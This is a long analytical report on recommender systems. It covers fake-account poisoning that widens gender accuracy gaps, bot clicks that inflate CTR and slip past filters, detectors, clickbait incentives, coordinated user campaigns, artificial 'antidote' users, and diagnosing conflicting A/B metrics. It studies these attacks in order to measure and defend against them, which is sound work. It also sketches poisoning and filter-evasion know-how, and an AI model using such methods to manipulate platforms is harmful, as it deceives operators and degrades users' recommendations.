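Yan and colleagues also tried seven defences. Using the median of the devices' updates instead of the average stopped the attack on both film datasets, but it made recommendations noticeably worse because it ignored most real users' updates too. It also failed once about 1% of devices were malicious. Some other defences made the attack stronger by removing the updates of real users with unusual tastes.

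### Widening the gap between men and women

Wang and Ge tried to widen the gap in accuracy between men and women by adding 180 fake accounts to MovieLens data with 6,040 users (about 3%) and 60 to Last.fm data with 587 users (about 10%). A program chose the fake accounts' actions and stated genders. It was trained on a stand-in recommender, without access to the models under attack.

These were NCF, a neural network, and LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items. The researchers trained each with and without a penalty for unfairness, then tested lists of 50 items on the last tenth of each user's history. The table gives NDCG multiplied by 100, before and after the attack:

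| Data and model | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NCF | 5.25 → 5.61 | 5.16 → 5.43 | 0.09 → 0.18 |
| MovieLens, NCF with fairness training | 4.42 → 4.68 | 4.47 → 4.76 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 6.06 → 5.90 | 5.87 → 5.63 | 0.19 → 0.27 |
| MovieLens, LightGCN with fairness training | 6.17 → 6.09 | 6.08 → 5.95 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| Last.fm, NCF | 24.64 → 23.67 | 24.44 → 21.46 | 0.20 → 2.21 |
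| Last.fm, NCF with fairness training | 26.08 → 26.69 | 26.13 → 25.44 | 0.05 → 1.25 |
| Last.fm, LightGCN | 26.01 → 23.29 | 23.86 → 19.27 | 2.15 → 4.02 |
| Last.fm, LightGCN with fairness training | 23.74 → 21.08 | 23.87 → 17.67 | 0.13 → 3.41 |

The gap widened in all eight cases, but accuracy rose in some and fell in others. On MovieLens with NCF, accuracy rose for both groups while the gap doubled, so a platform that tracked only overall NDCG would have seen only an improvement. On Last.fm with LightGCN, accuracy fell for both groups, by 2.72 for men and 4.59 for women.

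Wang and Ge also report that the attack widened the NDCG gap of the models with fairness training by 1,260% on average. This average is misleading because the largest percentage increases come from two gaps on Last.fm that started close to zero, at 0.05 and 0.13.

An attack can narrow the gap between men and women on one metric and widen it on another. When Wang and Ge adapted a rival attack, Revisit, for the same purpose, it narrowed the NDCG gap on MovieLens with NCF from 0.09 to 0.06 but widened the F1 gap from 0.08 to 0.17. Men had been ahead by 0.09 on NDCG, and after the attack women were ahead by 0.06. That swing of 0.15 is larger than the 0.09 swing that Wang and Ge's own attack produced. A platform should therefore record which group is ahead as well as the size of the gap.

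### Are these differences larger than chance?

Wang and Ge report no significance tests and no repeated training runs, although retraining a neural network from a different random start can change its scores. A rough calculation gives an idea of the uncertainty from the choice of users alone. If NDCG has a standard deviation of 0.05 between users, the standard error of the gap on MovieLens is:

0.05 × √(1 ÷ 4,331 men + 1 ÷ 1,709 women) = 0.0014

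The standard error is 0.14 in the table's units, so even the doubled gap of 0.18 is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The Last.fm data include 319 men and 220 women, so a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a standard error of about 1.8, nearly as large as LightGCN's increase from 2.15 to 4.02. The standard deviations are guesses, and comparing the same users before and after the attack would reduce the error somewhat, but no single row of the table is strong evidence.

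The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because the gaps in precision and F1 also widened in all eight cases, which chance alone would rarely produce. But the cases share the same users, the three metrics overlap, and a gap that starts near zero has little room to shrink. The attack probably works to some extent, though the size of its effect is uncertain. On Last.fm with NCF, the effect was largest with 20 fake accounts and weakened as more were added, which may be noise.

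The study was also entirely offline, so it didn't measure live CTR. A rise in NDCG from 5.25 to 5.61 might not lead to more clicks. At Ekstra Bladet, the method with the best NDCG didn't get the most clicks.

### Fairness training by a penalty in the loss

A model learns by minimizing its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The fairness training in Wang and Ge's study adds a penalty when the loss differs between two groups:

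total loss = L + λ × |L₁ − L₂|

L is the ordinary loss, L₁ and L₂ are the losses for men and women, and λ sets how much the difference between them counts. The researchers also smoothed the penalty near zero to make training easier. Suppose the groups are equally large and one model has an average loss of 0.50 for men and 0.60 for women. With λ = 5, its total is 0.55 + 5 × 0.10 = 1.05. Another model with a loss of 0.58 for both groups has a total of 0.58. The second model has the lower total, so training would select it, although its predictions are worse on average and much worse for men.

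Before the attack, fairness training did not always reduce accuracy. On MovieLens, the penalty lowered NCF's NDCG by 16% for men and 13% for women, but it raised LightGCN's NDCG for both groups and halved the gap between them. LightGCN's precision and F1 fell slightly for both groups, so its lists contained fewer relevant items but placed them higher.

On Last.fm, the pattern reversed. NCF became more accurate for both groups. LightGCN's gap nearly closed, from 2.15 to 0.13, because its NDCG fell by 9% for men and stayed the same for women. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each result comes from a single training run, but they don't support the assumption that making a recommender fairer reduces its accuracy by a fixed amount.

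The penalty also gave some protection against the attack. In all four comparisons, the gap after the attack was smaller with fairness training than without it. But on Last.fm with LightGCN, women's NDCG after the attack was lower with fairness training (17.67) than without it (19.27), and the gap was smaller only because fairness training lowered men's NDCG even more.

Fairness training may also give attackers something new to exploit, because the losses for the two groups include the fake accounts. If many fake accounts claim to be women and behave predictably, the loss for women looks low, and training does less to fit the model to real women's tastes.

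The same accounts can distort a fairness metric. Suppose precision is 0.30 for men and 0.24 for real women, but 5% of the accounts in the women's group are fake and have a precision of 0.90. The group's average becomes 0.95 × 0.24 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.273, and the measured gap shrinks from 0.06 to 0.027. Researchers can leave out the fake accounts in an experiment because they know which ones are fake, but the operators of a live platform usually don't have that information.

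### Fake clicks in the metric itself

Fake clicks can hide the harm they do. Suppose a recommender gets 5,000 clicks from 100,000 real impressions. After it retrains on polluted data, real users click less, but bots are also clicking on the items they want to promote:

| | Real users before | Real users after | Bots | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 102,000 |
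| Clicks | 5,000 | 4,800 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| CTR | 5.0% | 4.8% | 80% | 6.3% |

Measured CTR rises by 25%, while real users' CTR falls by 4%. Only about 270 bot impressions with the same click rate would be needed to hide that loss by bringing measured CTR back to 5.0%.

Metrics further from the click, such as purchases, are harder to fake. Suppose real clicks fall from 5,000 to 4,800 while bots add 1,600 fake ones. If 3% of real clicks lead to a purchase and bots never buy, purchases fall from 150 to 144, and purchases per measured click fall from 3% to 2.25%. Better recommendations would usually raise both clicks and purchases. Clickbait can also raise CTR and lower purchases per click, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that bots are responsible.

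Averaging CTR over users instead of pooling clicks limits the effect of bots only when they use few accounts. Suppose 5,000 real users see 20 impressions each, and their true CTR is 4.8%. If ten bots load 200 items each, the averaged CTR is 4.95%. If the same bot traffic comes from 400 accounts with five impressions each, the averaged CTR rises to 10.4%, because each fake account counts as much as a real user.

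An A/B test gives some protection, because random assignment tends to split the bots evenly. If the old and new versions each get the bot traffic in the table, their measured CTRs are 6.5% and 6.3%. Both figures are wrong, but the new version still scores lower. The protection fails if the versions affect bots differently. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes a website that classed visitors as bots if they did too much in a short time. A slower test version also slowed the bots down, so more bots in the test group got past the filter. An A/B test also can't detect damage to both versions from training on the same polluted log.

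Advertising companies have long filtered fake clicks because advertisers pay per click. Microsoft Advertising's *General and sophisticated invalid traffic filtration methodology* requires a minimum delay before a repeated click counts for billing, and uses machine learning to judge traffic quality. Filtering before this stage may affect up to a third of the traffic. Changing the filter can therefore shift CTR more than most changes to a recommender.

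The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) covers measurement of content as well as advertising, and includes examples of metrics reported by level of filtering. Recommender teams could likewise report raw and filtered CTR side by side. In the example, a filter that caught 90% of the bot traffic would lower measured CTR from 6.3% to 4.95%, which is much closer to the true figure but still hides three quarters of the fall. The training data need the same filter, or the model will keep learning from bots even when the platform measures CTR correctly.

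### What detection achieves

Wang and colleagues sort defences into filtering, which removes suspicious data before training, and robust training, which limits the influence of whatever remains. Most filters look for accounts that behave unlike real users or too much like each other. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of fake accounts. It worked against older attacks but missed a large share of the accounts their own attack created.

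Li and colleagues used a small language model to help detect fake accounts. Their system first picks out accounts that are unusually similar to others or interested mainly in unpopular items. The language model then uses the titles and descriptions of the items in each account's history to judge whether a real person would have chosen them. Across the three datasets, the system caught 99.4–100% of the fake accounts and wrongly flagged 0.07–0.51% of real ones. It was trained on examples of the same six attack methods, but it also caught at least 96.7% of fakes from two methods that weren't in its training data. None of these attacks was designed to evade it, so it may do worse against attackers who know how it works.

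Even a low false-alarm rate matters when fake accounts are rare. The next table applies the average rates on the news data to a service with 50,000 real users. It also includes an older detector, Catch the Black Sheep (CBS), which starts from suspicious actions and spreads the suspicion to connected accounts:

| Detector | Fake accounts | Caught | Real users flagged | Fakes among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
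| CBS | 500 (1%) | 432 | 835 | 34% |
| SemanticShield | 500 (1%) | 497 | 120 | 81% |
| SemanticShield | 25 (0.05%) | 25 | 120 | 17% |

In the last case, five of every six flagged accounts belong to real people. A platform might reasonably leave flagged accounts out of its training data, since wrongly excluding a real person there does little harm, but it shouldn't ban them without further checks.

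Results for one attack may not carry over to another. CBS caught most fake accounts in Li and colleagues' tests, but its AUC was at most 0.22 against Mao and colleagues' attack. Random guessing would score 0.5, so CBS usually rated real accounts as more suspicious than fake ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of at least 0.78, but a platform would need labelled examples to know to do that. A simple check for unusual combinations of items reached 0.72. Versions of the attack that were harder to detect also tended to promote the item less.

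Another approach is to monitor items instead of accounts. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) measures how far each new block of ratings moves an item's vector. On MovieLens, vectors barely moved after about 100 real ratings, so the system could treat a sudden jump as suspicious and leave that block out of training. This doesn't require knowing what a fake account looks like. But the method needs 20–25 real ratings from each group of users before it can assess an item, so it can't protect new and obscure items, which are the easiest to promote. It could also discard real ratings if opinion of an item changed suddenly.

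Filtering can also create unfairness. A detector that looks for interest in unpopular items can flag a real user who loves obscure films, and leaving such users out of training would make their recommendations worse. Robust training carries a similar risk when it gives less weight to unusual behaviour. Platforms should measure false alarms separately for different groups of users, and check whether makers of less popular items lose exposure when a filter is on.

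## How creators and real users shift the training data

Removing every fake account would still leave training data that people had shaped on purpose. Creators write headlines to suit the ranking, and groups of users agree to click on a neglected author's books. These clicks come from real people, so the accounts don't look suspicious. Researchers have also added artificial users to a recommender's data to make its recommendations fairer.

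### Creators and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Clicks may be a fair guide to quality while creators ignore them. But once a recommender uses clicks to allocate exposure, creators have a reason to raise them in the easiest way possible, and a misleading thumbnail is easier to make than a better video.

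Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game:

1. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality and how much "gaming" to put into it. Gaming means tricks that raise engagement but make the post worse for the user.
2. A user arrives, with some level of tolerance for such tricks.
3. The platform recommends the most engaging post among those the user would accept.
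4. The user reads the post if it is worth at least as much as doing something else.

A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends the post, and pays the cost of making it either way. In a simple version with example values:

engagement = quality + gaming

value to the user = 1 + quality − gaming

cost = quality + 0.1 × gaming

A post made without any effort is therefore worth 1 to the user. Gaming raises engagement as much as quality does, at a tenth of the cost. Four possible posts show what this leads to:

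| Post | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | Value to the user | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, without tricks | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| Pure clickbait | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Decent, with tricks | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Good, with more tricks | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.98 |

Pure clickbait beats the good post that uses no tricks, although it takes an eighth of the resources to make and is worth nothing to the user. This is also unfair to the good post's creator, who gets no exposure.

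Users refuse pure clickbait with a gaming level above 1, so a creator who wants to add more tricks has to add enough quality to keep them interested. Quality and gaming therefore rise together, and the most engaging posts have the most of both. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who are all equally tolerant. In the last three rows, engagement still rises with quality, but the value to the user is always zero.

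### When random recommendations are better for users

If two creators compete, neither can settle on one fixed post, because the other would make a slightly more engaging one. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, each spends a random amount between 0 and 1. With the example values, the post that the user sees has these averages:

| Platform recommends | Quality | Engagement | Value to the user |
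|---|---|---|---|
| The most engaging post | 0.52 | 2.03 | 0.003 |
| The post of highest quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| A random post | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Ranking by engagement gets the platform three times as much engagement as ranking by quality, but gives users almost no value. Random recommendations give creators no reason to work on quality or tricks, so they make effortless posts worth 1.

In this model, random recommendations are always better for users than ranking by engagement if users are equally tolerant and an effortless post is worth something to them. If such a post is worth nothing to them, users get no benefit from either system. When some users are more tolerant than others, either system can be better. Ranking by engagement can be better if the two groups are similar enough, because a post that is barely acceptable to a less tolerant user is worth something to a more tolerant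 one.

A short A/B test could miss the whole effect. Suppose a platform ranks by quality, so no creator uses tricks, and then tests ranking by engagement on 1% of users. Without tricks, engagement equals quality, so both versions recommend the same posts and the test shows no difference. Creators would add tricks only after the platform released the new ranking to everyone. Engagement would then triple while the value to users fell from 1.67 to almost zero. Keeping a holdback group on the old ranking would not fully reveal the damage either, because the group would still see posts made for the new ranking.

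Ranking by engagement can reduce engagement. If users fall into many groups with very different levels of tolerance, each creator can realistically target only one group. Reaching one group brings little reward, so creators invest little in quality. In an example by Immorlica and colleagues, with two creators and tricks that take no effort, average quality is at most 1 divided by the number of groups. With ten groups, that limit is 0.1, compared with an average quality of 0.67 under ranking by quality. With enough groups, total engagement is also lower than under ranking by quality.

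### Does cheaper gaming help?

In the model, if tricks take more effort, creators put more of their effort into them and less into quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, so that creators don't waste effort working them out.

In the example, average quality is 0.67 if tricks are free, 0.52 if they cost 0.1 and 0.14 if they cost 0.5. The value to users rises across the same three cases, from 0 to 0.003 to 0.083, because creators use fewer tricks when tricks cost more. If the cost fell, raters who scored only the substance of each post would report an improvement, while surveys of users would show a slight decline. Publishing the formula could also help people who run fake accounts, but the model doesn't include them.

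### Evidence on how creators respond

Users in the game differ in tolerance but not in interests, so the game doesn't capture how often random recommendations on a real platform would show a football fan a knitting video. Users in the game also know what a post is worth before they open it, whereas real clickbait works because people don't know this. The comparison with random recommendations is therefore better evidence about creators' incentives than about what would happen if a platform stopped ranking.

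Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the link between quality and gaming in survey data on tweets. They used how angry readers judged the author to be as a proxy for gaming, and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation was 0.13 in Twitter's ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was indistinguishable from zero. Likes are a form of engagement, so the result may show only that angry tweets get more likes.

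Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio later made a similar argument about misinformation in *Ranking for Engagement*. They model a loop in which users' behaviour changes the ranking and the ranking changes what users see. Giving likes and shares more weight raises engagement, but also spreads more misinformation and increases polarization. In this model, even users who aren't trying to influence anyone can distort the data.

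Clementson (November 2026) argued in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that researchers should study how ranking affects the supply of posts. People who post learn which messages spread and write more of them, so the posts available to everyone gradually change. This could happen even if a ranked feed had no measurable effect on its readers' beliefs over three months, as in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The article is a commentary, so it offers an explanation to test more than new evidence.

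Removing the ranking might not remove the incentive to post low-quality news, since links to it got more likes even on Mastodon's chronological feed. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to follow the same creators before and after a ranking change and compare them with similar creators on a platform whose ranking stayed the same.

### Users who click for others

Some users also try to influence what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. On TikTok, for example, readers have organized to interact more with posts by marginalized authors they believe the algorithm suppresses.

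Fedorova and colleagues analyse when such a campaign works. Their recommender breaks the table of users and items down into patterns of taste. Each pattern has a strength, or singular value, and the system drops any pattern that is too weak. If a number of people like one video equally and like nothing else, the strength of the pattern is:

strength = rating × √(number of fans)

Suppose four popular videos have 25 fans each and a niche video has four, and each fan rates their favourite video 5. Each popular video's pattern has a strength of 5 × √25 = 25, and the niche video's pattern has a strength of 5 × √4 = 10. If the system drops every pattern with a strength of 15 or less, it has no information left about the niche fans' tastes and recommends a popular video to them.

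Now nine fans of each popular video, 36 people in all, agree to rate the niche video 4. This raises the weakest pattern in the data to a strength of 17, so the system keeps it:

| | Honest ratings | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Niche fans who get the niche video | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Popular-video fans who get their favourite | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Value of recommendations to users (sum of true ratings) | 500 | 520 |
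| Engagement (sum of all ratings given) | 520 | 664 |

The campaign closes the gap between the two kinds of users and gives exposure to the niche video without making anyone's recommendations worse. The 36 organizers gain only if they care about the niche fans or the video's maker.

The result depends on how highly the organizers rate the niche video. If they rated it only 2, the weakest pattern would have a strength of 13 and the system would still drop it. If they rated it above 5, the system would start recommending the niche video to the organizers instead of their own favourites.

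### What the proof covers

Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign improves recommendations under these conditions:

- The majority and the minority like entirely different items, and the majority's patterns are stronger.
- The fans of the promoted item like nothing else.
- The organizers are numerous enough, and rate the item highly enough, to lift it above the system's limit.
- Their rating stays below what every majority user gives their own favourite.
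- The organizers' own tastes aren't too concentrated on one popular item, since the system could otherwise treat their campaign ratings as part of that item's pattern.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a campaign that fails to meet one of them may still work. An algorithm can calculate a suitable rating, and the result still holds if the organizers' estimates of other people's tastes are slightly wrong. Other minority users, whose favourites the campaign doesn't promote, may still get poor recommendations.

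The proof also shows why a platform that counts engagement may benefit from a protest against its own algorithm. In the example, engagement rises by 28%, while the value to users rises by only 4%. All of the added engagement comes from organizers rating a video they don't care about, which counts because engagement is defined as the sum of all ratings. The platform may not earn more money, however, because advertisers may pay little to reach people who open a video only to promote it.

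### A test on book recommendations

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea with data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users to pick two of four young-adult books for each reader. The model almost always picked popular books, even for readers who had chosen less popular ones.

The researchers then simulated a campaign for ten little-known authors. They selected 80% of the users whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books. Each of these users added one of the ten authors' new books to their shelf, along with one, three or seven older books, each by a different author from the ten. With one older book, the model recommended the promoted book in 145 of 149 cases where a test user had chosen it, up from 47 without the campaign.

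Accuracy fell by at most 0.2%, but the measure was lenient. It counted a recommendation as at least partly correct if one of the two books was right, which random picks would achieve 83% of the time. The campaign was also unrealistically large. The researchers expect smaller ones to work, but they didn't test any because retraining the model required a lot of resources.

The experiment shows that coordinated readers can change a recommender that doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. But the simulated readers all followed instructions, and no rival group was trying to promote other books, so the result doesn't establish that real campaigns on TikTok have done the same.

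### Artificial users who make a system fairer

A platform can also add data itself. Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2019), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, adapted a data poisoning method to create what they call antidote data, which are ratings from artificial users that make recommendations to real users fairer or less polarized. The platform changes neither the real ratings nor the algorithm. The method works in a loop:

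1. Give each artificial user some starting ratings.
2. Train the recommender on the real and artificial ratings together.
3. Measure unfairness among the real users only.
4. Calculate how a small change in each artificial rating would change that unfairness.
5. Move each rating slightly in the direction that reduces unfairness, keep it within the allowed scale, and repeat from step 2.

Like fake ratings, artificial ones work by moving the items' vectors, and step 4 calculates how far. If every user and item has a one-number vector, raising an artificial rating by one point moves the item's number by:

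k ÷ (Σ p² + k² + λ)

Here k is the artificial user's number, the p's are the numbers of the real users who rated the item, and λ is a constant that keeps the numbers small. If k, λ and every p equal 1 and the item has ten real ratings, the item moves by 1 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.083.

Rastegarpanah and colleagues first used the method to reduce polarization, which they defined as the average variance of an item's predicted ratings across users. They added ten artificial users to a set of MovieLens ratings from 1,000 users. Polarization fell from 0.55 to 0.29, while the typical error on known ratings rose only from 0.80 to 0.83 on a five-point scale. However, the top recommendation changed for 84% of users.

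To test fairness, they measured how much the average squared prediction error varied between users. With 20 artificial users, this variation fell from 0.109 to about 0.08 on ratings that the method had not seen. The best results came from two shortcuts that give every film either the lowest or the highest possible rating and copy the same profile many times. One version of the full optimization slightly increased unfairness, to 0.116 with 20 artificial users, possibly because it fitted the training ratings too closely. The data came from the most active users and most-rated films, so the method might work less well for occasional users.

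### FairRoad's gains and costs

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *FairRoad*, improved on this method by adding artificial users one at a time and choosing which items each should rate. They tested it on simulated course ratings and on Yelp reviews, using four measures of the gap between men and women:

- Value unfairness compares how far the system over- or underestimates each group's ratings of an item.
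- Absolute unfairness compares the size of the errors and ignores their direction.
- Overestimation unfairness counts only predictions that are too high.
- Non-parity is the difference between the two groups' average predicted ratings.

The table shows the Yelp results with artificial users equal to 2% of real ones. Each row comes from a separate run that targeted that measure:

| Target | Unfairness before | Unfairness after | Typical error before | Typical error after |
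|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.697 | 0.698 |
| Absolute | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.697 | 0.701 |
| Overestimation | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| Non-parity | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.697 | 0.698 |

FairRoad barely changed accuracy and reduced unfairness by between 9% and 24%. The older method lowered value unfairness to 0.117, and a fairness penalty in the loss lowered it to 0.123. Adding the same number of random profiles raised overestimation unfairness by 0.005, which is as large as FairRoad's improvement, so its result on that measure is weak evidence. The evidence is clearer for value unfairness, which FairRoad lowered by 0.024 and random profiles raised by 0.004.

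The Yelp data had gender labels for only 1,316 of the 6,931 users, and the researchers had inferred those labels with a software tool. The results therefore don't show whether the system became fairer to the unlabeled users. Prediction error also doesn't show whether people would click more or less on the new recommendations.

Reducing one kind of unfairness can increase another. In the simulated data, targeting overestimation lowered it from 0.144 to 0.099 but raised non-parity from 0.041 to 0.057. Fang and colleagues therefore developed a way to target two measures at once. When the best changes for the two measures conflict, the method removes the part of each change that works against the other. It reduced overestimation to 0.108 and non-parity to 0.035. Adding the two changes together reduced overestimation to 0.104 but raised non-parity to 0.052.

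### Who alters the data, and who knows

Adding artificial ratings can serve opposite aims. Rastegarpanah and colleagues could also use antidote data to increase polarization, which they suggest for systems whose predictions are too uniform. Wang and Ge's attack widened the gap between men and women on MovieLens with fake accounts equal to about 3% of users, while FairRoad narrowed such a gap on Yelp with 2%. The technique isn't harmful in itself, so a platform has to judge its effects on real users.

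Rastegarpanah and colleagues point out that a third party who can't change a system's existing data or algorithm could still supply antidote data. An outsider who did this secretly, even with good intentions, would be choosing a definition of fairness for everyone. If that person tried to reduce overestimation, non-parity might get worse, and the platform's engineers wouldn't know why.

Even a platform that adds artificial users to its own training data can create problems by hiding them from its staff. Fang and colleagues wanted their artificial users to resemble real ones so that the platform's filters wouldn't delete them. Labeling the artificial accounts and exempting them from the filters is safer. Engineers can then leave them out of CTR and fairness scores, retrain without them to measure their effect, and delete them if real users' recommendations get worse.

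Organized readers are harder to classify, because they are real people and may announce their campaign publicly. Their clicks don't reflect what they want to read, but do show that they want an author to be seen. A group trying to bury a rival author's books could use similar tactics, and the logs might look much the same. If the platform knows about a campaign, it can compare participants' behaviour with that of other readers. If those other readers finish and recommend the promoted books, that is good evidence that the platform had overlooked books worth showing.

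## Diagnosing metrics that move in opposite directions

When an A/B test ends with more clicks and lower survey scores, six checks help distinguish a real trade-off from chance, a shift in the mix of users, a short-lived reaction or fake clicks. They are ordered from least to most effort. The first four mostly use data the platform already has, while the last two can take weeks. A result may have several causes, so an analyst who finds one should remove its effect and continue to the next check.

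### Step 1: Noise

The analyst starts with a 95% confidence interval for each change, which shows how small or large the true effect could plausibly be. For a percentage change between two independent groups of users, the margin on either side of the estimate is:

margin = 1.96 × √(SE of new value² + ratio² × SE of old value²) ÷ old value

SE stands for standard error, and the ratio is the new value divided by the old one. If clicks per user rise from 5.0 to 5.1 and both figures have a standard error of 0.02, the rise is 2.0% with a margin of 1.1 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from 0.9% to 3.1%. In simulations with at least 200 users per group, Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, found this formula about as accurate as the older, more complicated Fieller's method. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on language models in a live product, uses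 Fieller's method. Both methods need standard errors calculated from each user's totals. In one of Deng and colleagues' simulations, treating page views as independent gave a standard error of 0.0052 when the true one was 0.0090.

If the confidence interval includes zero, the metric may still have changed, but the direction is uncertain. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on Microsoft's MSN homepage in which page views per user rose by 0.5%, enough to matter to the business. The interval ran from about −5% to +5%, and the test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. Survey metrics often have this problem because few people answer. A statistically insignificant fall in satisfaction alongside a significant rise in CTR is therefore not evidence that satisfaction stayed the same.

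Fairness gaps need a further correction, because noise makes groups look more different than they are. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that on average:

measured variance between groups = true variance + average squared standard error

Suppose average accuracy has a variance of 0.0004 across five age groups, and each group's average has a standard error of 0.015. Noise contributes 0.015² = 0.000225, more than half of the measured variance. Bootstrapping, which recalculates a metric on many random resamples of the data, doesn't remove this noise and adds more. Lum and colleagues' estimator subtracts both sources of noise. On a widely used income dataset, differences between groups were significant under the usual measures but not under the corrected one.

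*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that noise can't explain. A gap of 0.06 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11 counts as 0.01, and a gap whose interval includes zero counts as zero. This prevents false alarms but can hide real unfairness to small groups, whose intervals are wide. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that estimates for minority subgroups can have extremely high variance even in large datasets. The platform should therefore also report the interval, so that nobody mistakes a lack of data for fairness.

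### Many metrics at once

If a new version changes nothing, testing 20 independent metrics at the 5% level still gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. With eight metrics, the chance is 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of metrics, so each of 20 metrics would need a p-value (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equally good) below 0.25%. The correction makes real effects harder to detect. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) reports a simulated product test in which spreading the error rate over three metrics lowered the chance of detecting a real improvement from 78.5% to 65.4%. A platform should therefore name a few decision metrics before the test and treat surprises in the others as leads to follow up.

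Some platforms instead control the false discovery rate, which is the share of significant results that are false. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) argues that this method suits genomics, where researchers expect many true effects, better than A/B tests. It cites an estimate that about 70% of nearly 5,000 effects tested on the platform Optimizely were zero. At that rate, 100 tests at the 5% level would produce 3.5 false alarms. If the tests also detected half of the 30 real effects, 19% of the significant results would be false, even with one metric per test.

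The right correction also depends on what each metric is for, as Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, their account of Spotify's rules. If a rise in any one of several metrics would justify a release, each extra metric adds another chance of a false success, so these metrics need the correction. Guardrail metrics don't, because a version must pass all of them. However many guardrails there are, a harmful version still has to pass the test on the metric it harms. But each extra guardrail makes it more likely that a harmless version will be rejected. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Testing on enough users to raise each chance to 96% would keep the overall chance above 80%.

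Checking a test repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking many metrics does. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, stopping at the first significant result in five looks raised the false-alarm rate to 14.2%. The best remedy for a borderline result is to run the test again. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a key satisfaction metric rose with a p-value of 2.9%. The rise vanished when Bing repeated the test with twice the traffic.

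### Step 2: Denominators and composition

Completed plays can rise while the completion rate falls. Suppose users of the old version start 100 plays and complete 70, while the same number of users of the new version start 110 and complete 75. The completion rate falls from 70% to 68.2%. If the new version kept the original 70 completions, its ten extra plays added five more and lowered the rate without making anyone worse off. But users may have completed only 66 of the original 100 plays and nine of the extra ten. When the share of titles with a thumbs-up fell at Netflix, its researchers couldn't fully separate these two explanations.

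To check whether extra plays explain a fall in completion rate, an analyst can report completions and plays separately, each per assigned user. If completions per user rise while the rate falls, extra plays may explain the fall, and the analyst can estimate bounds for the original plays, as Netflix did. If completions per user also fall, extra plays can't be the whole explanation.

Click-through rate (CTR) can be misleading because it can fall while clicks rise. In a test at MSN, Microsoft moved a group of links higher on the page, and the group's CTR fell by 40%. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the page had displayed these links 200% more often and that clicks on them had risen by 74%. Revenue also rose, because these links earned more than the ones that lost clicks.

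The mix of users behind a metric can also change:

overall rate = Σ (group's share × group's rate)

To remove the effect of a changed mix of groups, the analyst weights each group's rate in the new version by that group's share in the old version. If the difference between the versions disappears, the groups behaved as before and only their shares changed.

The number of users in each version should also match the plan. If a platform planned an equal split but has 100,000 users in one group and 98,000 in the other, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 100,000 tests. Engineers call this a sample ratio mismatch. The platform can't trust any of the metrics until it finds the cause, such as a crash that removed some users from the log.

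Faulty logs can create a difference between groups even when the groups are the right size. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which extra code slowed a page slightly, yet users seemed to click more. When a user leaves a page, some browsers cancel the message that records the click, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. Safari sometimes lost more than half of them, while Internet Explorer kept sending them. A rise in clicks that appears only in some browsers suggests a logging error.

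### Step 3: Subgroups

A metric can rise in every subgroup and stay flat overall if the new version moves people between subgroups. Dmitriev and colleagues saw this at Bing when they separated users who had seen extra links under a search result from those who hadn't. Sessions per user rose significantly in both groups but not in total. An example with invented numbers shows how:

| | Old version | New version |
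|---|---|---|
| Saw extra links | 100 users, 10.0 sessions each | 80 users, 10.75 sessions each |
| Did not see them | 100 users, 5.0 sessions each | 120 users, 5.33 sessions each |
| Everyone | 200 users, 7.5 sessions each | 200 users, 7.5 sessions each |

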